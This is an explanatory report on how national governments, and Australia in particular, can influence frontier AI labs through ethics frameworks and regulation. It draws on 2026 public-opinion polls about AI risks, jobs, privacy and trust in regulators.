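# Public concern about advanced AI and what national governments can do to shape it

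## What an AI ethics framework is and what counts as influence

An AI ethics framework is a government document that sets out principles for people who develop or use artificial intelligence (AI), usually with no penalty for ignoring them. By the spring of 2019, governments or their advisers in Australia, Japan, Singapore and the European Union had all published one, at least in draft. AI has since become an everyday product, and around a billion people use the services of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. But only a few companies build the most capable systems, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. A government elsewhere that publishes a framework is addressing firms outside its reach, and even in the United States and China a list of principles has no legal force. People disagree about how much such documents can change what the companies do, compared with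 the companies' own rules, international bodies and the market, partly because they mean different things by "change".

### Frontier labs

The systems at issue are general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build products on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how a developer makes one. The developer first collects and cleans an immense number of examples from the internet. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) until the model has picked up the patterns in the data. In post-training, the developer rewards answers it wants and penalises those it does not, running tests in between. Finally, it combines the model with a chat window, filters and other software, releases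 the result and keeps updating it. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is open-weight. Otherwise, customers use the model through the company's own service.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable of these models. Lawmakers who need a more precise definition have based it on the amount of computation used in training. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. This threshold will soon cover more than the most capable models. In May 2025 the research group Epoch AI projected, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), that about 10 notable models would have passed it by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. California's technology department must therefore review the definitions every year, as the National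 Law Review explains.

There are few frontier labs mainly because running one is so expensive. Developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and staying in front takes far more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's planned spending on computing power for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Some of that money pays for answering customers' questions, and much of the rest goes to experiments, because a company at the frontier has to find out for itself which ideas work at scale. Epoch AI points out that a company further back can learn from the leaders and skip many of those experiments. It can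 also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a cheap technique called distillation. This lets followers catch up part of the way, but distillation can't advance the frontier by itself because it needs a stronger model to copy.

The five top developers whose computing power Epoch AI tracks are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, all of them American or, in Google DeepMind's case, part of an American company. China comes second by most counts. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI index, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. (Stanford HAI's web summary of the chapter gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, a similar ratio.) "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so the list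 makes countries outside the first rank look closer to the frontier than they are. Chips are at least as concentrated as models, with five American companies controlling about two-thirds of the world's computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate.

The United States and China are thus the two host states, meaning countries where a frontier lab has its headquarters and falls directly under national law. A middle power here means a country or bloc with a sizeable market or regulatory weight but no frontier lab of its own. This definition is close to the one in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), where France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but their estimated computing power is below California's threshold.

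### What a government can do, in order of force

Ethics frameworks sit at the mild end of a range of instruments.

| Instrument | What the government does | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | States values, such as fairness or safety, that developers should respect | Criticism |
| Guidance | Explains in practical steps how to follow a principle or an existing law | Criticism, and perhaps a weaker position if a regulator investigates under the existing law |
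| Voluntary commitment | Obtains a public promise from a company | Embarrassment, but no legal penalty |
| Testing agreement | Arranges for public experts to examine a model | Loss of official goodwill |
| Binding rule | Imposes a duty that a regulator or court can enforce | A fine or a court order |
| Licence | Requires permission before a company trains, sells or exports a model | Penalties for acting without permission |
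| Ban | Forbids a model, an ability or a use outright | Removal from the market, and penalties |

Testing agreements usually involve an AI safety institute, a government body that examines advanced models but in most countries cannot block them. In pre-deployment testing, the institute checks a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons, before the public can use it. Licences include export controls, which require a company to get government permission before it supplies a technology to foreign persons.

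Schwab and colleagues distinguish three kinds of ban. A government can prohibit an ability regardless of how anyone uses it, a particular use regardless of what the model can do, or a harmful result regardless of its cause. The choice determines when officials can act. They can enforce a ban on an ability only if somebody tests the model first, whereas a ban on a harmful result applies once the harm has happened.

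California's act is an example of a binding rule. It requires a lab with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The lab must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. These duties don't require the lab to wait for an official's approval, so the act is much stronger than a principle but much weaker than a licence.

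Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are in binding law.

### The wave of ethics frameworks, 2016 to 2019

Statements of ethical principles, the mildest kind of framework, came first and multiplied quickly. The standard survey of the period, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), collected 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, 88 percent of them issued after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18, so companies were drafting principles at the same time as governments and about as fast. The survey includes documents from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Microsoft, and a discussion paper from Australia's industry department.

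The United States and Britain produced more than a third of the documents, while Africa and South America produced none of their own. China is also missing, at least partly because the researchers included only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The survey therefore covers the United States well but hardly covers China, the other host state.

Jobin and colleagues sorted the documents' contents into eleven principles. Transparency appears in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60, privacy in 47, doing good in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. No principle appears in all 84. A 2020 follow-up for the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, extended the review to 116 documents and again found no principle common to all of them.

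The documents shared headings but often meant different things by them. Some writers took transparency to mean publishing source code, while others meant disclosing the uses of data, the limits of a system, or who was investing in it. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that assigned it named developers, designers, institutions or "industry". The principles also conflicted. Removing bias may require larger and more varied datasets, while respecting privacy requires giving people more control over their data. A lab could cite the same framework to justify gathering more personal data or less, so the framework would hardly explain its decision.

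The documents were also vague about their intended audience. Twenty-four were written for the issuer's own staff or members, 27 for several groups, and only five specifically for the private sector.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt for the view that principles without audits or legal sanctions rarely give lasting protection. That may well be right, but the 2019 survey cannot settle it, because Jobin and colleagues studied what organisations wrote, not what anyone did afterwards. They also observe that in some fields non-binding guidance has affected decisions about as much as legislation has.

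### Five points of influence

To find out what anyone did afterwards, one has to look at the models. A government measure influences a frontier lab, in the sense used here, if it changes a model at one of five points:

- Training: which data the lab uses, how much computing power it spends, and which behaviour it rewards.
- Testing: what the lab checks before release, who does the checking, and whether outsiders see the results.
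- Alteration: changes to a finished model or to the safeguards around it, such as a new filter or a further round of post-training after a test has found a fault.
- Release: whether, when, where and to whom the lab offers the model, and whether it publishes the weights. Withdrawing a model counts too.
- Use: what customers, public bodies and the lab's own staff may do with the model once they have it.

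The boundaries between these points blur a little because labs go back and forth between post-training and testing. Changes at some points also affect more people than changes at others. Every product built on a model inherits the abilities it developed in training, so a change there reaches users in every country, while a rule on use in one country's schools may not affect anyone elsewhere. Open-weight models leave much less opportunity for influence at the later points, because the developer cannot recall them and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards fairly easily.

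They also differ in visibility. The public can see when a release is late or a website is blocked, but training happens out of sight. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and several leading labs no longer disclose how much data they use. Finding no change in training after a government acts is therefore only weak evidence that none took place. Finding no change in release is much stronger evidence.

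### The counterfactual test

A change at one of the five points counts as influence only if the company would not have done the same without the measure.

Suppose a ministry publishes the principle that AI should be safe, and a lab called Northgate welcomes it. A month later Northgate delays a new model by six weeks to add a filter against instructions for making weapons. The ministry takes the credit, although Northgate had scheduled the filter the previous autumn because a large bank would not buy the model without it. Northgate also adds the same filter in countries that have no such principle. Northgate agreed with the principle and acted in line with it, but would have done the same without it. If the ministry had also asked for tests in the national language, which Northgate had never planned, and these had exposed a fault that Northgate then fixed, the ministry would have had influence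 on a small scale.

Nobody can observe what a lab would have done without a government measure, so judging whether the measure influenced the lab depends on indirect evidence. If the lab's plan is older than the measure, that counts against influence. If the lab changes its model in only one country, it is probably responding to something in that country. An action that loses the lab money or customers is better evidence of influence than one it would have profited from anyway, and a practice that stops when the measure lapses is better evidence than one that continues.

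According to the text of California's act, the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025. Crediting the law for all the plans published a year later would repeat the Northgate ministry's mistake. The law's own contribution is probably narrower. A large lab that materially changes its plan must now publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, and a lab must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it.

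Executives' statements to legislators are even weaker evidence. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate that the federal government license frontier models. Two years later, according to ITU, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Neither statement shows how OpenAI trained or tested its models.

The test can also work in a government's favour. A lab may adopt its own rule to head off a law, and critics cited by Jobin and colleagues suspected that companies published their principles in the 2010s for this reason. If the lab would not have adopted the rule without the threat of a law, the threat counts as influence, even if no law followed.

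### Four forces

Four forces act on the labs at these five points. National governments use the instruments in the table. The labs set their own rules, which they can tighten or relax. International bodies such as the United Nations and the G7 group of large economies issue codes and convene summits. In the market, customers, investors and competitors reward some of the labs' choices and punish others.

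In practice the forces mix. The best-known example is the Brussels effect, the tendency of firms to follow European Union rules worldwide because separate versions of a product would cost more. Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of the unresolved debate over whether it holds for AI. One argument is that a lab can cheaply sell the same model everywhere and supply fuller paperwork in Europe. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market is expensive. If the second argument is right, a change that began with a European rule would reach users in Sydney or São Paulo through the market. It would still count as the rule's influence, because the lab would have had no reason to make the change without the rule.

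## What the public fears and whom it trusts to act

Public opinion can influence a frontier lab through two of these forces, because voters can press a government to act and customers can stop paying. Pollsters asked about AI many times in 2026, mostly in the United States, and large majorities said that AI is moving too fast and that the government should do more about it. Yet Americans use AI more every year, and most doubt that their government can regulate it well.

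### How worried people are

The non-partisan Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In its survey of 22–28 June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52 percent in summer 2023. It has hardly changed since, while AI models have improved greatly.

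The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports for Pew that worry about the pace of AI has also grown, and that young adults are driving a rise in concern about the environment and education.

Nearly two-thirds of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly in two polls taken eight months apart. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted on 17–23 February, found that 63 percent held this view. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, put the figure at 64 percent, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Another 27 percent thought the speed about right,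 and 8 percent thought it too slow.

Most of these people want AI to slow down rather than stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found this, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, supports it. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, and 47 percent of respondents chose slowing down, while 30 percent chose a stop to powerful new systems until someone can evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it.

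Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, and that view held steady across two 2026 surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Both surveys asked almost the same people whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) covers 1,330 adults surveyed between 17 February and 20 March, and *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) covers 1,320 surveyed between 16 June and 19 July. In the spring 65 percent chose "too little" and in the summer 68 percent did, a difference within the margin of error. Only 8 percent chose "too much" either time. Annenberg's full tables show a majority for "too little" among Democrats (80 percent in the summer), Republicans (58 percent) and even people who use AI heavily (63 percent).

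Australians are at least as uneasy. In *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), a poll by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, 64 percent said AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits, and 34 percent said the opposite. In 2024 the split was 52 to 45. The institute surveyed 2,013 people on 2–15 March, according to Property Update (2026). In November a newer Lowy figure was 65 percent, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* recorded a similar shift in September, after a week of public warnings about AI.

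Much of the world is calmer about AI than Americans are. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, only 16 percent of South Koreans and 19 percent of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, cites a 30-country Ipsos survey in which 59 percent of people saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. North Americans and Europeans tended to be the least excited and the most nervous, while Chinese respondents were among the most excited.

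### Which fears rank highest

None of these surveys measures concern about jobs, misuse, privacy and loss of control on a single scale, so ranking them requires combining several American polls from 2026.

| Fear | What the pollster asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Will AI make your personal information more or less secure? | 71% less secure | Gottfried and colleagues, February |
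| Privacy | What effect will AI have on privacy and data security over 10 years? | 69% negative | Annenberg, June–July |
| Jobs | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs over 20 years? | 71% fewer | Pew Research Center, June |
| Jobs | What effect will AI have on employment over 10 years? | 58% negative | Annenberg, June–July |
| Misuse or loss of control | Which concerns you more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so? | 52% humans, 33% agents | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
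| Loss of control | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |

Privacy is the public's top concern about AI, or level with jobs. Annenberg asked about thirteen areas of life, and most people expected AI to do harm in four of them: privacy, children's safety online (61 percent), jobs and the accuracy of online news (51 percent). 57 percent expected it to help medical research. Annenberg warns against ranking all thirteen together because it asked about seven in the spring and six in the summer, but the top four all come from the summer survey, so they can be ranked against each other.

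People are more likely to expect AI to reduce employment overall than to fear for their own jobs. While 71 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce employment, Annenberg found that 41 percent of those in work worried about losing their own job or some of their hours. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, only 11 percent of people thought it very likely that AI would replace their current job within five years. A 37-country Pew survey found that the expectation of job losses is widespread (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). It is more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). The United States was the third most pessimistic country (TechSpot, 2026, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*). In Australia, 76 percent expected fewer jobs.

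Loss of control is harder to rank among the public's fears. Quinnipiac's 73 percent, which combines the very and somewhat concerned, is the highest number in the table, but the question was whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and a person can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility. When respondents had to choose, concern about misuse by humans exceeded concern about autonomous agents by 19 points. Yet about 8 in 10 adults told the Associated Press and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said it of promoting innovation. These answers are compatible, because people often want protection against a disaster even if they think another is more likely.

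The limited Australian evidence shows a similar order of concerns. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) lists jobs, privacy and criminal misuse as the top concerns. Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025) reports that in July 2025, people surveyed by the Australian National University rated the use of AI to attack Australian people and businesses among the five most serious of 15 possible threats over the next decade.

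The order of the public's fears matters because different fears call for action at different points of influence. A government that wants to protect privacy can regulate the data that labs train on and what customers do with a finished model. Filters and other alterations can make misuse harder. Loss of control is mainly a matter for testing and release. Job losses don't fit any of the five points well, since a lab could meet every safety standard and still sell a model that does a bookkeeper's work. So a framework could change the models a good deal without addressing job losses, one of the public's two largest fears.

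### Whom people trust

Most Americans have little trust in either the government or the companies. In February, 67 percent told Gottfried and colleagues that they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Both times, 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none.

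People elsewhere trust their own governments more. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025, and an average of 54 percent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States came last with 31 percent, just behind Japan and Hungary. Britain had 39 percent, Australia 46 percent, and Singapore, which came first, 81 percent. (A chart description on Stanford HAI's web page gives Singapore 91 percent, but that appears to be an error, because the chapter's text and the chart's labels both give 81.) The ranking doesn't include China.

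Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed people in 25 countries about whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government and 53 percent trusted the European Union, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that national governments will steer AI, because the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, were the least trusted of the four.

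Australia is a fairly clear example of a middle power's position. Cyber Daily's *Australians' faith in AI is almost non-existent* (2026) reports that only 4 percent of the 1,511 people surveyed for the country's privacy regulator felt they could trust AI companies. Digital Watch's *Australian privacy concerns rise as trust in AI companies falls* (2026) reports that health services and federal government agencies were trusted most. Research for the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation that funds a campaign for AI safety rules, found that Australians hold government most responsible for managing the risks and trust it most to design the rules. The foundation's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) calls government the "default regulator" in people's minds. Taken with the 46 percent from Ipsos, these findings make the Australian government the most trusted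 candidate, though none of the candidates is strongly trusted.

### Wanting rules from a government one distrusts

In February and March 2026, 67 percent of Pew's respondents doubted that the American government could regulate AI effectively, and 65 percent of Annenberg's thought the government had regulated it too little. Both samples represent American adults, and the two figures add up to 132 percent, so at least 32 percent of Americans must hold both views, sampling error aside. The true share is probably much higher.

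The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because the confidence question was about what people expect from the government, while the regulation question was about what they want from it. Someone who expects the government to regulate AI poorly has good reason to want it to do better. Many people may also have meant by "not confident" that the government would do too little, which is nearly the same as wanting more regulation.

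Party loyalty explains part of this distrust. Between 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and 2026, under Donald Trump, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent. Among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 percent. To a large extent people were judging whoever was in office, since nothing about how American regulation works explains why the two parties moved in opposite directions. People can distrust an administration and still want the state to have the power to regulate AI.

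Another explanation is that people turn to government because they trust the companies even less. That fits Australia but not the United States, where more people lack confidence in the government (67 percent) than in the companies (59 percent). Many Americans may want someone else to act. The proposal that 86 percent supported in the Quinnipiac poll was for "independent" safety standards, which suggests neither the federal government nor the AI companies. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, 52 percent chose the federal government and 15 percent the states, but a third weren't sure.

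### Wording, sponsors and samples

The share of Americans who favour more regulation ranges from 41 to 86 percent, depending on the question. Annenberg's 65 and 68 percent came from asking whether the government had done enough so far. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an academic survey in all 50 states, asked whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough. Many people chose a third option, "not sure", while 41 percent said "not far enough" and 27 percent "too far". In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59 percent chose strict regulation because of the risks, and 25 percent chose minimal regulation to promote innovation.

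The trust figures are just as sensitive to wording. In the spring of 2025, Ipsos found that 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", while Pew found that 44 percent trusted it to do so "effectively". This 13-point gap is larger than most of the changes over time that make headlines.

The alternative to regulation that a poll question offers can also tilt the answers. Ipsos and Google asked people in 2026 which mattered more, advances in science and medicine through AI innovation or the protection of affected industries through regulation. Worldwide, 58 percent chose innovation and 41 percent chose regulation, and Americans also favored innovation. Google sells AI, and the question describes regulation as protection for industries without mentioning safety. Quinnipiac's question has the opposite problem. It mentions slower development as a drawback of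 regulation, but most Americans already think development is too fast, so they may see that as a second benefit.

Campaigners also commission polls. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) reports that the Safe AI Campaign, which Minderoo backs, surveyed Australians on 20–28 January 2026. In that survey, 46 percent said that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, though the campaign also wrote in its summary that "most" people think so. Six weeks later, the Lowy Institute, which has no such campaign, found that 64 percent held this view. Lowy offered only two answers, and 98 percent of people picked one of them. A survey that also lets people call the risks and benefits about equal will nearly always produce a smaller figure. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and Anthropic, which sells it, also publish opinion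 research, and the wording of their questions is worth checking before relying on their headlines.

Some of these opinions also rest on little knowledge of AI. Rutgers asked 5,154 adults in July 2026 to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48 percent, about what guessing would produce. People who use AI every day scored 49 percent, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics. Rutgers used volunteers from an online panel, whereas Pew and Annenberg recruit at random, so its exact figures deserve less weight. In Australian focus groups for the Minderoo Foundation (2025), participants knew little about how AI works and grew more negative as the conversation went on, which suggests that they were partly forming their views during the discussion.

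News seems to have affected public opinion less than one might expect. Quinnipiac released its September poll after much-publicised warnings about rogue AI agents, which could have inflated fears about human survival. But 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, barely changed from March.

A poll's wording and sponsor can therefore change its result by 20 points or more, but the Annenberg, Rutgers and 50-state surveys all found that more Americans want additional regulation than want less. These polls can't show a mandate for a particular measure, because "regulation" in their questions could mean anything from published guidance to a licence.

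### From opinion to votes and laws

Voting on AI may require people to give up something else they want, whereas agreeing with a pollster does not. American voters would also struggle to know which party to choose. Few adults told the Associated Press and NORC that either party was better at handling AI, although 67 percent disapproved of Trump's record on it. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. AI regulation drew the most "about the same" answers, at 24 percent. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, thinks either party could benefit by persuading people that it has the right approach. He may be right, but until a party does so, politicians risk little by ignoring the majority. AI may also become a partisan issue soon, since even in this survey 73 percent of Democrats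 and 8 percent of Republicans thought Harris would have handled it better.

Customers put little pressure on the labs either. Pew found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users said they were worried about AI. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 70 percent of the more than 2,300 people surveyed by the Tech Policy Design Institute said they would use AI more under strong rules. If they meant it, regulation would be good for business, though the American figures suggest that use grows quickly with or without it.

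Opinion has had its most visible effect on data centres, the buildings that house the chips. Opposition to a new one nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent between Annenberg's two surveys. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, has collected more than 7,300 responses and concludes that public opinion can decide whether a project goes ahead. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from a Washington think tank on technology policy, quotes its pollster's view that the opposition reflects growing concern about AI in general. Annenberg's results count against this, at least over those four months, because opposition rose while views on AI and its regulation did not change. A data centre is much easier to block than a model because it is a local matter with a local decision-maker. Blocking a site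 could affect training by limiting a lab's computing power, but the company can usually look for a site in another town.

No published study appears to show that public opinion has changed an AI law or a decision by a frontier lab, and some evidence suggests that governments can disregard it. Trump rejected a slowdown, citing competition with China, even though most Americans think AI is moving too fast and the leaders of some labs were asking for a slowdown. Some commentators treat the Chinese public's enthusiasm for AI as a strategic advantage. Lowy Institute's *The AI “enthusiasm” gap is a dangerous misnomer* objects that this view nudges Americans to give up a debate that a democracy needs. In Australia, focus groups in 2025 almost always preferred "strong rules" to "minimal rules", but the government dropped its plan for mandatory rules that year.

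## Australia's voluntary principles, 2019 to 2025

The Australian government published eight voluntary principles for AI in November 2019. By September 2024 it had decided that these were not enough and had proposed ten binding "guardrails" for companies that build or use high-risk AI. It dropped the proposal in December 2025. Australia had no frontier lab of its own in these six years, so its case is a good test of how much a framework can achieve mainly by persuasion.

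### Writing the framework

The government funded the work in its May 2018 budget and gave it to Data61, the data-science arm of the national research agency, CSIRO. According to CSIRO, a steering committee from industry, government and community organisations guided the researchers, who held workshops in four cities during 2018. They studied cases in which AI had done harm, reviewed work on AI ethics in other countries, and proposed eight draft principles in an April 2019 discussion paper. In its consultation notice, *Artificial Intelligence ethics framework*, the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science asked the public to say by 31 May whether these were the right principles and whether anything was missing.

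Some of the replies were scathing. Salinger Privacy (2019), a consultancy, compared the paper to a birthday party planning guide that leaves out the guests, the food and the cake. Roger Clarke, a privacy and technology consultant, objected that Data61 had analysed the risks inadequately, written principles of very limited scope and failed to face the need for regulation. Access Now, a digital-rights group, warned against ethics without a foundation in human rights.

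Australia's learned bodies emphasised different things about advanced AI. *Comments on "Artificial Intelligence"*, from the Australian Academy of Science and ANU, applauded the initiative but urged the government to recognise AI as a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for an invention that changes many industries, as electricity did. ACOLA's *Data61 Discussion Paper* (2019), from the council of Australia's learned academies, described many of AI's opportunities as "still many years away". That was a reasonable view three and a half years before ChatGPT, when most AI systems did a single job, such as recognising faces or scoring loan applications. There was little reason for the framework to treat a handful of foreign developers as a special case.

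The department had a revised text by 2 September, but people who had made submissions learned of it only from a news report in November, Clarke complains. In the draft, an AI system "must" generate net benefits for people. In the final version it "should" benefit them. The final list, in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019), is as follows:

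- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI systems should do good for people, for society at large and for the natural world.
- Human-centred values: they should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
- Fairness: they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
- Privacy protection and security: they should respect privacy and keep data secure.
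- Reliability and safety: they should work reliably for their intended purpose.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when they are dealing with AI and when it significantly affects them.
- Contestability: people whom an AI system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its results.
- Accountability: identifiable people should answer for a system's results, and humans should be able to oversee it.

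Contestability is one of the more concrete of the eight principles. According to the department, people need enough access to the information the algorithm had, and to its inferences, to challenge a decision effectively. Decisions that significantly affect someone's rights should also have oversight that includes human judgment.

Suppose a bank uses software built on a frontier lab's model to help assess a home loan application, then rejects it. The principle doesn't specify whether the bank or the lab should hear the applicant's complaint, how quickly, or what remedy the applicant can get. Even the threshold for a "significant" effect depends on the context. The bank could satisfy the principle by having an employee reconsider the application, and the lab would not have to do anything. The passage about inferences is more demanding, because labs cannot fully explain how their models arrive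 at an answer. A lab that took it literally would have to train its models differently, but nobody could force it to.

### The 2024 guardrails

In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the government consulted the public again. It concluded in January 2024 that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm. On 5 September 2024 it published both a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which set out ten guardrails for organisations that use AI, and a proposal for mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings (Allens, *Moving towards responsible AI*, 2024). The standard was partly preparation for regulation, because companies that adopted it would develop practices that the law was likely to require later.

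The proposal, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), reported that the "overwhelming view" in submissions to the 2023 consultation was that voluntary compliance with the principles was "no longer enough" in high-risk settings. The department also found gaps in existing law. Many statutes assume that a human makes the decision, regulators cannot see how developers trained their models, and people harmed by AI may struggle to prove it. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, so the department wanted developers to prevent harm before a product reached the public.

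A system could count as high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants. The department also proposed to cover every general-purpose model, since nobody can foresee all of a model's uses, but it asked whether a threshold of computing power would be better. It set out ten duties, several of which could have applied to work inside a frontier lab.

| Proposed guardrail | What it could have changed at a frontier lab |
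|---|---|
| 1. Publish a process for accountability and legal compliance | Nothing in the model directly |
| 2. Identify and reduce risks | Testing and alteration |
| 3. Secure systems and govern data | Training, because developers would have to obtain data legally and disclose its sources |
| 4. Test models and monitor them after release | Testing |
| 5. Allow human control or intervention | Alteration and use |
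| 6. Tell people about AI decisions, interactions and content | Use |
| 7. Let affected people challenge a system's use or results | Use |
| 8. Share information with other companies in the supply chain | Use |
| 9. Keep records that outsiders can check | Testing |
| 10. Certify compliance through a formal assessment | Testing, and release if certification had to come first |

The government could have imposed these duties by amending the laws for each sector, passing a framework law that linked them, or passing a single AI act for the whole economy. It acknowledged that developers abroad built most highly capable models, and it wanted to match foreign rules to keep compliance costs low. The draft therefore borrowed heavily from the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill. A lab that already met the European rules would have had little left to change, which would have made compliance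 easier but limited what Australia could add.

The consultation lasted a month, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* made no recommendation but questioned how the proposal paper defined high-risk and general-purpose AI. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024), thirteen academics agreed with the government that existing regulation was not fit for purpose.

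### The retreat of late 2025

On 21 October 2025 the government replaced the voluntary standard with the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which also replaced the ethics principles for industry. The guidance condenses the ten guardrails into six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. Most of the businesses consulted had wanted something shorter and easier to act on, especially for small firms. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page now describes the eight ethics principles mostly in the past tense, although the department also calls the new guidance "aligned" with them.

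The guidance is more useful to a developer than the principles were. It advises developers to build in a way for people to understand, challenge and appeal an AI decision, and to consider passing information about such challenges to the businesses that deploy the system. The lab in the loan example would therefore have a role in making the decision contestable. The National AI Centre also warns that frontier systems may have unknown abilities and that nobody can test every possible use. But its advice to developers, such as publishing documents about a model's risks and adopting leading safety practices, largely describes what frontier labs already did. OpenAI, for example, had published a long account of GPT-4's risks in March 2023.

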